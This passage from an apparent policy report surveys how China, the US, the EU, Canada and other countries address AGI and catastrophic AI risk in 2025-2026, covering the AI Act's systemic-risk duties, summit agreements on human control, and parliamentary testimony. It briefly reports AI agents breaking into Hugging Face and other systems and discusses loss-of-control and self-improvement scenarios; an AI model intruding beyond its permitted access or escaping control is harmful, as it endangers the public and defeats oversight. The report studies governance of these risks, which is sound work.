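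The government's orders to its ministries best fit the view that growth comes first. In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same sentence as its commitment to preventing risk. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice". The AI+ targets concern how many people use AI, not how capable the best model is.

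The lack of capability goals in China's published targets weakens the claim by some Americans that China is making an all-out push for AGI, since a government in such a race would be expected to set at least some. The targets aren't conclusive, because the government could have secret goals and Chinese companies can pursue AGI without instructions. A focus on adoption doesn't make China safe, either. If nine in ten people use AI agents by 2030, a widely copied fault could do great harm long before anyone builds AGI.

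### The talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion published as the visit began, credited Anthropic's Mythos model with putting AI safety back on the agenda. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the meeting had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. However, the two governments signed nothing on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

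By the time Xi came to Washington in September, officials had held a first round of dialogue. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that they were discussing limits that Trump rejected in public. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the meeting, which contained the phrase "always under human control" and an offer to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

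The phrase goes back at least to Xi's 2023 initiative, and a Chinese diplomat had already used nearly the same words at the UN Security Council in 2025, so Chinese officials are unlikely to have invented the concern for Trump's benefit. But the phrase doesn't specify which people should be in control, and any government could endorse it without changing how it builds or tests AI.

The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The channel may be the most valuable result of the year, because if an American model broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would urgently need to know whether it was an attack or an accident. But the channel will work only if the other side answers,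 and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. His government uses that term for all AI, so the remark doesn't show whether they discussed vastly superhuman machines. The US had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders as still divided over international rules.

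The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

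Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks recorded this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's account is still plausible, because Xi would have given up little by agreeing. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government had already called for keeping weapons under human control.

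In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in writing. Bessent's version covers far more military activity, but it leaves open which actions are "major" and whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved". Without a written text, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement.

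## The European Union

The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to assess whether their most capable models could cause large-scale harm, including by escaping human control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies that don't comply. The Act never mentions AGI, and it contains no plan for what governments should do if a company loses control of a model anyway.

### Von der Leyen on extinction and AGI

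On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read the European Parliament the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023), she said AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated", which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She gave no probability or date for extinction.

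Her proposals were much milder than her warning. She asked Parliament and the member governments to adopt the AI Act quickly and wanted a global panel of AI experts like the one for climate change. The UN's scientific panel, which reported in July 2026, is close to what she described. She also offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train AI models, so she evidently didn't think more AI development in Europe would add much to the danger.

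By 2025 the Commission was citing AGI mainly as a reason to invest. That year von der Leyen told a budget conference that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, and the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan anticipated a leap towards AGI. She didn't define "approach", so nobody can strictly check her forecast, but it looks much better now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

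Von der Leyen spoke about the dangers of AI again on 16 September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing danger from models that improve themselves. She said the heads of the leading companies had told her "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models". In both speeches she relied on warnings from people who build AI, whereas Andy Burnham, two months later, could quote an assessment from his own government's institute.

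Von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier". The European Commission's official summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), describes a meeting with the main laboratories about how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts" to do so. This leaves the companies to set the pace. The summary gives no date for the meeting. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied the phrase "almost wholesale" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Its origin doesn't make it a bad idea, but a regulator that adopts a company's language should at least explain what pace it would consider too fast.

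### From risky uses to risky models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when its officials thought of AI mostly as a set of products. Their draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict rules on others, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. This scheme didn't fit a chatbot that could do all of these things and also write computer viruses.

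After ChatGPT exposed the lack of rules for the models underlying such systems, Parliament voted in June 2023 to add them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite von der Leyen's September 2023 speech as a sign that catastrophe narratives are creating political lock-in, but Parliament had voted before she gave it. France, Germany and Italy then argued that developers of these models should only have to follow codes of conduct. In December 2023, negotiators compromised by putting light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk".

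The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Negele and colleagues point out that this is a far lower bar than AGI, since a model could meet it without being able to do any economically valuable work. Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models.

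*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and able to spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve, and lawmakers did not have to decide when AI becomes AGI.

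The Act's Recital 110, an explanatory passage, lists examples of risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could harm a whole city, field of activity or community. Harm to a city is much smaller in scale than harm to humanity, which von der Leyen had mentioned three months before negotiators reached a deal on the Act.

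The recital also lists bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic works on systemic risk from AI and identified 13 categories, from loss of control to environmental damage and harm to animals. An official could therefore enforce the systemic-risk rules without ever working on catastrophic risk.

### The computing threshold and the duties that follow

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A cluster of 10,000 advanced chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to perform that many. The threshold is a tenth of California's. Tech Jack Solutions, using data from the research group Epoch AI, reported about 12 models above the threshold in late April 2026 and more than 30 in May. The increase probably reflects a change in counting,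 since developers are unlikely to have trained 18 such models in two weeks.

Training computation is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, but it becomes a worse guide to a model's capabilities over time. Negele and colleagues report that the computation needed to achieve the same performance roughly halves every eight months. At that rate, a model trained two years later could match one that took 10^25 operations with only about an eighth as many. It would fall well below the threshold but could help a terrorist just as much. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it "think" for longer, and the threshold doesn't include that extra computation.

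The Act addresses this problem mainly by letting the Commission add smaller models to the list. However, the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A company could argue that its cheap model no longer qualifies because newer models are more capable, even though its own is still just as dangerous.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the company must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

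The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do these things in more detail than the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess for its most capable models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition covers milder cases than the one Bengio, Clare and colleagues use.

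Under the Code, a company works out how its model might cause each kind of harm, tests for the relevant abilities, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. It should release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office can disagree, but neither the Act nor the Code gives a number for acceptable risk, so two companies could estimate the same chance of losing control of their models and one could release its model while the other cancelled its release.

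The Code is voluntary, because companies may show in other ways that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed it in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

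The powers took effect just after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company's blog post. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. OpenAI could argue that the deadline didn't apply if the models weren't yet on the EU market, since most of the Act's duties begin when a model enters that market. If that argument is right, the Act has a serious gap, because a laboratory can lose control of a model long before selling it.

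On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

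The AI Office had by then begun requesting information from AI companies. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler represents such companies and had found the office very cooperative until then. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may prove more useful than the requests because employees are often the first to know that a model has misbehaved.

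The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the EU AI Act's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each model above the threshold in May, and the companies are now releasing models faster.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed parts of the AI Act but not its systemic-risk duties, which cover loss of control. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* finds that the law rolled back nothing already in force, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake it for a broad pause. The law also gave the AI Office a larger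 role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### A study of Europe's preparedness for AGI

In December 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published the most thorough study so far of what AGI would mean for the EU. Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 sources and concluded that AGI, which they define in terms of economically useful cognitive work, could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

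They first compared existing forecasts, which vary widely. In 2023, Epoch AI combined forecasts based on explicit models and found an 8% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive by 2030, and a 27% chance by 2050. Forecasts based on judgement gave 25% and 57%. In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away. By late 2024, it put AGI in 2031.

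Negele and colleagues then looked for something that would stop progress before AGI, such as a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas. They found reasons why progress might slow, including the electricity needed for data centres, which could exceed the entire generating capacity of Poland by 2027. They found no single obstacle that looked decisive. This is a sensible way to test the forecasts, but it can't show that AGI will arrive in the 2030s, and they argue only that the possibility is serious enough to plan for.

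In one assessment, Europe did poorly on all three measures of preparedness: whether its governments understand frontier AI, whether it has any leverage over the technology, and whether its strategies are coherent and well funded.

| Measure | EU or Europe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget of the body that studies frontier AI | €46 million (AI Office) | €113 million (Britain's institute) |
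| Share of the world's AI computing power | About 5% | US 75%, China 14% |
| Notable AI models produced in 2024 | 3 | US 40, China 15 |
| Gap behind the best models | 6 to 12 months | China 3 to 6 months |
| Advanced chips in planned or expected facilities | About 500,000 in five "gigafactories" | More than 1 million at OpenAI alone |

Several of these figures measure competitiveness more than safety. A country with no frontier companies can still prepare for a disaster, much as a country without nuclear reactors can prepare for fallout. The AI Office's budget matters more for catastrophic risk, as does its lack of a mandate on defence and national security, which remain with member states. France was the only member state with its own AI safety institute.

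Europe's best source of leverage is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Europe also has a large market that AI companies want to sell to. Negele and colleagues doubt that the EU would use either under pressure, because member states have divergent economic interests and have hesitated in trade disputes with the US. The same doubt applies to Regnier's threat, since recalling a leading American model would probably anger Washington, and companies know this.

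Negele and colleagues' main recommendation is that von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", which a technically credible and politically prominent author would deliver within six months. It would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without becoming dependent on others, how its institutions can adapt, and how it can help keep the world stable. The proposal is modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which von der Leyen announced in the same 2023 speech as the extinction warning. They admit that a year after Draghi finished, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of his 383 recommendations.

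They prefer a report to immediate action because mistakes could waste hundreds of billions of euros and the EU may have time for only a few attempts. But at the rate they cite, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months. It would almost double during a six-month study, so the study would be out of date when published.

None of the three AI initiatives in the Commission's summary of the 2026 speech is such a report. The Commission publishes an annual Strategic Foresight Report, but Negele and colleagues describe it as a survey of broad trends over 10 to 20 years that leaves policy choices open. The EU's main defence strategy, the Strategic Compass, doesn't treat AGI as a distinct challenge. Parliament raised the issue early, observing in a February 2017 resolution on robotics that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, but the resolution was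 mostly about who should pay when a robot causes damage.

### Duties for companies and plans for governments

The EU's answers to the four questions depend on which text a reader picks up.

| Text | AGI | Worst outcome | Likelihood or date | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's speech, 2023 | Not named | Extinction, in the researchers' words | None | Support for the AI Act and a global panel |
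| AI Act, 2024 | Not named | A chain reaction affecting up to a city | None | Legal duties, an enforcement office and fines |
| AI Continent Action Plan, 2025 | Named | None in the passage on AGI | The next generation of models | Investment in computing, data and skills |
| Code of Practice, 2025 | Not named | Loss of control and weapons of mass destruction | Companies make their own estimates | A voluntary way to meet the Act's duties |

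The AI Act is the strongest planning commitment on advanced AI of the cases so far. It has a responsible body, legal duties, dates and penalties, while the White House Accord has only promises. Lawmakers also avoided the argument over AGI by regulating models according to their abilities and size. A company with a very large model has the same duties whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never, and a government sceptical about AGI can support these duties because they also cover hacking. The companies, which know most about their models, have to carry out the duties and show a regulator how they have done so.

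But these duties all depend on the company still controlling its model. The Commission enforces a recall by giving the company an order, which a company that has lost control of its model can't obey. Even if the company can obey, a European recall, like the proposed British kill switch, wouldn't reach servers in America, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

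The Act also does little to prepare governments. It doesn't apply to AI that member states use solely for defence or national security, whereas the draft British ban would bind the state. It doesn't require any government to rehearse a loss of control, decide who would isolate infected networks, or keep hospitals running while that happened. Other EU rules cover ordinary cyberattacks and would help, but they weren't written for an adversary that can copy and improve itself. Risto Uuk, who also works for the Future of Life Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacks "a credible answer to what Europe will do" if nobody can show that a system remains under meaningful human control. Fines are a weak substitute because, like liability in Chinese courts, they do little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would destroy it too.

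Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU agree in advance on events that would trigger faster decisions, such as the arrival of a model that can work by itself on tasks that take a person a month. They cite a trend that would bring AI to that point, with a 50% success rate, by 2031. Agents already often finish tasks that take a person a day. If the length of these tasks doubles every seven months, it would reach a working month after about four doublings, around the middle of 2029. Member states would have about two and a half years before then to agree on what the trigger should set off, and a single government can veto EU decisions on foreign policy and tax.

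## AI strategies in other countries

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) reports that more than 60 countries had published national AI strategies by 2025. Most of these countries have no company that trains frontier models, and few have a market large enough to influence the companies that do. Their governments could still prepare for AGI, but the strategies seldom show whether they are doing so.

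### Counting words in official documents

Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Athens University of Economics and Business, examined AI documents from eleven countries, the EU and several other international bodies. Their paper, *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, concluded that none of the countries' official documents addresses AGI.

They also took ten keywords from academic work on AI and calculated each word's share of each country's text. "AGI" was not one of the ten. The results for three of the words follow.

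| Country or bloc | Main texts examined | "Risk" | "Safe" | "Ethic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Voluntary guardrails and a proposal for binding ones | 0.885% | 0.681% | 0.227% |
| EU | AI Act (2024) | 0.885% | 0.198% | 0.015% |
| Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan and a peer's bill (both 2025) | 0.742% | 0.513% | 0.044% |
| Israel | Policy on regulation and ethics (2023) and draft privacy guidelines | 0.674% | 0.215% | 0.368% |
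| Canada | Guide to a proposed AI law (2022) and the national strategy | 0.529% | 0.200% | 0% |
| United States | Two memos on federal agencies' use and purchase of AI (2025) | 0.516% | 0.301% | 0.015% |
| India | National strategy (2018), data and internet laws | 0.236% | 0.111% | 0.211% |
| Japan | Interim report and AI bill (both 2025) | 0.230% | 0.035% | 0.207% |
| South Africa | Policy framework (2024) | 0.167% | 0.195% | 0.528% |
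| Norway | National strategy (2020) | 0.053% | 0.057% | 0.184% |
| China | Rules on algorithms and generative AI | 0.046% | 0.139% | 0.093% |
| Russia | National strategy, ethics code and two laws | Not given | Not given | Not given |

"Risk" makes up about one word in 113 in both Australia's documents and the EU's AI Act. But Australia's guardrails were voluntary, while companies that break the Act can face very large fines. How often a document uses the word therefore reflects how much its drafters wrote about risk, but doesn't show what they were prepared to do about it.

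The figures also don't seem to match the lengths of the documents listed. All of China's are multiples of about 0.046%, which suggests that a single mention makes up that share of the text. If so, the researchers counted a text of only about 2,200 words in which "risk" appeared once, although they list four sets of Chinese rules. Britain's smallest figure is 0.002%, which is possible only in a text of at least 40,000 words, several times the length of the two British documents on the list.

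The choice of documents matters more. Koundouri and colleagues' American texts include a memo on how agencies should buy software, which was unlikely to mention AGI. For Britain, they used the 2025 growth plan and left out the 2021 strategy, which names the risk of misaligned AGI. Their Chinese texts don't include the standards committee's frameworks, which warn that AI could try to seize control from people. Their conclusion may well be true of the documents they read, but not of everything these governments have published.

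A search for a term also misses passages that describe the same thing in other words. Russia's 2019 national strategy, which is on the researchers' list, doesn't use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", but it sets basic research the aim of creating "universal (strong)" AI that can think and solve varied problems as people do. It adds that success could have both good and bad consequences. Such a search would also miss Joe Biden's executive order.

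Koundouri and colleagues collected 1,639 academic papers on AI law and 1,015 on AGI. They found that the number of papers on AI law was growing faster, and took this as a hopeful sign that legislation could keep up. But Japan was in their lowest group for papers on AI law, and the lower house of its parliament still passed an AI bill in April 2025, while they were finishing the study. Legislators evidently don't wait for scholars and can also ignore them, which is a reason to doubt that growth in papers shows legislation can keep up.

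### How governments looked ahead

A strategy that doesn't mention AGI might still come from a government that studies the future carefully. Azin and Zandhessami looked for signs of such study in 20 national strategies published between March 2017 and September 2021. Two coders checked each strategy for eight methods of foresight, the organised study of possible futures.

The study found expert panels in 80% of the strategies, horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) in 65%, scenarios in 55%, and public workshops in 35%. Only 25% used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote.

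These percentages are probably too high, because the coders also counted "implicit" use, where a strategy's drafters seem to have applied a method without mentioning it. By that standard, almost any working group of specialists might count as an expert panel. Asking experts is also a fairly weak form of foresight if they all come from companies that want to sell AI.

Azin and Zandhessami then scored how closely each method was connected to the strategy's goals and policies. A method scored one out of three if it merely appeared in the same document as a policy, and three if the drafters explained how one led to the other. Technology roadmaps had strong links to research funding, whereas public workshops had weak links to regulation. Governments seem to have studied the future mainly to decide what to invest in. This fits their goals, since 95% of the strategies aimed at economic competitiveness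 and 45% at national security.

None of the twelve goals the study coded for was about catastrophic risk. Britain's 2021 strategy is in the sample, but the coding scheme had no category for its sentence about misaligned AGI. The study can therefore show whether governments considered the future, but not whether anything about it alarmed them. It also describes trends in strategies up to 2025, although the newest strategy in its table was published fourteen months before ChatGPT was released.

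### Countries that want AGI and countries that fear it

Russia's strategy treats AGI as both a goal and a possible source of harm. South Korea combines the same two views in more practical measures. In 2025 its science ministry proposed an AGI research programme of about 1 trillion won. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses.

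India's older documents were mostly about development, as the slogan of its 2018 strategy, "AI for All", suggests. But the AI governance guidelines that its technology ministry published in November 2025 include loss of control among the risks to manage. Those guidelines appeared six months after Koundouri and colleagues' study, which partly explains India's silence in the study.

Japan has put the most emphasis on attracting developers. Koundouri and colleagues quote the government's ambition to be "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, imposes no fines, and the government's main way to put pressure on a company that violates people's rights is to name it publicly. Australia moved in a similar direction. Koundouri and colleagues described it as progressing towards binding standards, but in December 2025 its government dropped the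 idea of mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws, while setting up an AI safety institute.

Officials may have considered catastrophic risk from AI even if their country's domestic documents don't mention it. Of the eleven countries in the Athens study, all except Norway, Russia and South Africa signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Japanese and Australian diplomats had accepted its warning of catastrophic harm long before the researchers searched their countries' domestic documents.

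A panel at an AI summit in February 2026 also discussed AGI, and Digital Watch's *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Responsible Governance* (2026) reproduces the discussion. The Indian moderator said that India hadn't paid much attention when AI was coming and might now make the same mistake with AGI. An Israeli panellist expected AGI within three to seven years, but his evidence was mainly that ordinary Israelis had stopped finding the idea absurd. The head of Norway's largest research institute declined to endorse those dates and said the timing would depend on how much money people spent. None of the three was announcing government policy.

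### Superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament

Canada published a national AI strategy in March 2017, before the other countries in Azin and Zandhessami's sample. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of their work there. Canadian members of parliament have questioned witnesses about human extinction at greater length than legislators in most other countries.

IT Business' *AI systems with WMD power will be here soon* reports that Jérémie Harris of Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, warned Canadian MPs that AI as powerful as weapons of mass destruction could be two years away. The MPs were studying a proposed AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and Harris wanted it to ban systems that needed more than a set amount of computing power. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

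The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics took up AI again that autumn. On 1 December, it heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety company Conjecture (*Evidence*, 2025). Leahy asked Canada to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction, to start negotiating an international ban on it, and to prevent anyone from building it in Canada.

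Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, raised the concern that other countries might take the lead if Canada slowed down. Alfour replied that stopping wouldn't hurt Canada, because no country could control a superintelligence and any country that built one would endanger itself. This is a good answer if control is impossible, but if a developer had even a modest chance of keeping control, every other government would have reason to fear coming second. Canada has less at stake in this argument than the United States. Because the leading laboratories are outside Canada, a ban there alone would do the country little harm but would also prevent very little.

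Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked whether public bodies such as Canada's AI Safety Institute were important, and what they should measure. Alfour suggested tracking how many people a company needs to develop its next AI system. That number would fall towards zero as AI took over the research, so it could give some warning of recursive self-improvement. This proposal is more useful than most made at such hearings, because an institute could ask companies for the figure now. Lapointe found the testimony "very disturbing", but was confident that countries could succeed if they negotiated in good faith.

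On 26 January 2026 the committee heard Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked him which "specific evidence-based risks" justified urgent action and how to avoid policies driven by fear (*Evidence*, 2026). Tessari L'Allié conceded that present harms, such as scams and chatbots that had encouraged suicide, did not by themselves justify a response from the whole government. He thought they mattered because of where the technology was heading. He also thought an international agreement would take so long that work on it had to begin early.

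Barrett was not persuaded about the order of priorities and concluded that "we might first have to address these very real and serious challenges", meaning suicides and sexual deepfakes. Tessari L'Allié's organisation had proposed stronger defences against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois doubted that this would be enough. He asked whether defence was a losing strategy against systems that kept getting more powerful, and whether someone would eventually have to stop their development. Tessari L'Allié agreed that in the long run only an international solution would work.

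The committee did not hear a balanced sample of experts at these sessions. Leahy was an adviser to ControlAI, and Alfour had helped found it. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* lists ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, as another witness on 26 January. A week later, according to openparliament.ca, MPs heard two witnesses from the Future of Life Institute. Hardy remarked that earlier witnesses had been very positive about AI, so members had heard other opinions. But several of the witnesses who told them about extinction worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may have seemed to members.

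ControlAI also testified to the House industry committee and two Senate committees, and says one of its staff briefed 34 Canadian lawmakers in February 2026 alone. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, which goes further than the binding regulation British politicians endorsed. The Canadian signatories include Judy Sgro, a former Liberal minister, and William Stevenson, a Conservative MP. The *Campaign Statement* also claims that leading scientists and company heads consider AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", though the Center for AI Safety's statement didn't compare the size of the two risks.

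### What followed in Canada

The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology held six meetings on AI between February and May 2026 and heard 29 witnesses. Its interim report, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026), was published on 18 June. The report formally defines both AGI and superintelligence, which is rare in official documents.

Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology recorded that many experts had warned it of an existential threat, but it made no recommendation specifically about superintelligence. It did ask for a law with mandatory testing before release, an independent regulator, and the precautionary principle as a guide. In Canadian practice, that principle means a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone a decision when there is a risk of serious or irreversible harm. Applied to AGI,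 it would support early action, because nobody will have full certainty before someone builds it. But the committee left emergency planning for superintelligence to a later phase of its study, for which the Senate had set a final report deadline of 31 December 2026.

The Canadian government had published a new national strategy two weeks earlier. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts the strategy's spending at more than C$2 billion, mostly to increase the use of AI and teach people about it. The AI Safety Institute received C$50 million, or at most 2.5% of the total.

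In September, after Jacob Coxon's warning, someone at a conference in Montreal asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether AI posed an existential risk. The Canadian Press's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) reports that he didn't answer directly. The table shows how the warning changed between the witnesses and the minister.

| Speaker or text | What they called it | Worst outcome | Likelihood or date | Action |
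|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy, December 2025 | Superintelligence | Extinction | By 2030 or sooner | International ban |
| Tessari L'Allié, January 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI | A crisis the world might never recover from | Possible in two to five years | Cabinet priority and a treaty |
| Senate report, June 2026 | AGI and superintelligence, both "hypothetical" | "Existential threat", in the witnesses' opinion | None | A general AI law; emergency planning later |
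| Solomon, September 2026 | No term | "We take all the risks seriously" | None | Funding for safety research |

On the same day, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. LawZero is trying to build "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. The project therefore addresses the danger Solomon wouldn't discuss. The investment is probably the largest planning commitment to technical safety that either government has made, but it won't protect anyone if companies continue to build AI that does pursue goals.

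The government began by legislating on harms that Canadians had already seen. A bill it introduced in June would restrict social media for people under 16 and put new duties on chatbot services. Barrett, whose party is in opposition, had suggested a similar order of priorities.

*MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026), published exactly a year after Leahy and Alfour testified, reports that members of several parties are interested in a permanent committee on AI. Existing committees are overloaded with studies of how AI affects particular industries and groups, so an MP could support a permanent AI committee just to reduce that workload, as with the select committee proposed in Washington. An Irish parliamentary committee has gone further in one respect by including a national register of AI risks among its 85 recommendations, according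 to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*.

### Why many strategies leave AGI out

Age explains some of the omissions, as with India's 2018 strategy and Norway's 2020 strategy, but Koundouri and colleagues also included texts from 2024 and 2025. The researchers suggest that lawmakers may think existing laws are adequate, or that special laws can wait until someone has built AGI. Waiting would be risky because a government might then have only months to legislate.

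A lack of frontier developers doesn't explain very well why some countries' documents leave out these risks. The United States has most of the leading developers, yet the two American memos left them out, as South Africa's framework did. Canada has far fewer developers, and its senators defined superintelligence in a glossary. Officials in a country without developers may see little point in planning for a technology they can't influence, and the Israeli panellist thought small countries should work with developers on the design of AI instead of trying to regulate it from outside. But such a country also has a good reason to prepare, because it would suffer from a loss of control that it had no power to prevent.

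Urgent needs probably count for more in poorer countries. "Ethic" was the most common of the ten keywords in South Africa's framework, which emphasises inclusive development. A minister there who spent scarce money on superintelligence would have to explain why it came before electricity or jobs. But India has similar pressures and eventually listed loss of control as a risk. Listing a risk takes almost no money, so poverty better explains why a country doesn't spend on it than why its strategy doesn't mention it.

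Distrust of the concept is the hardest explanation to test, because an official who thinks AGI is a marketing term will leave it out, but so will one who believes in it and expects colleagues to laugh. Interviews could distinguish the two, as Evjen's did on a small scale in Finland and Norway. Comparing the same ministries' documents from before and after the incidents of 2026 could also distinguish them, since officials who left AGI out only for fear of ridicule would now have much less reason to do so.

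## National risk registers and planning for the long term

A government that leaves AGI out of its AI strategy may still be preparing for it, because emergency planners seldom work from AI strategies. Many start from a national risk register, which lists serious dangers to the country and scores them for likelihood and impact. The scores influence which dangers get their own plans, stockpiles and exercises. A register is therefore one of the first places to check whether ministers' concern about AI has reached the people who would have to respond to a disaster.

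### How Britain scores a risk

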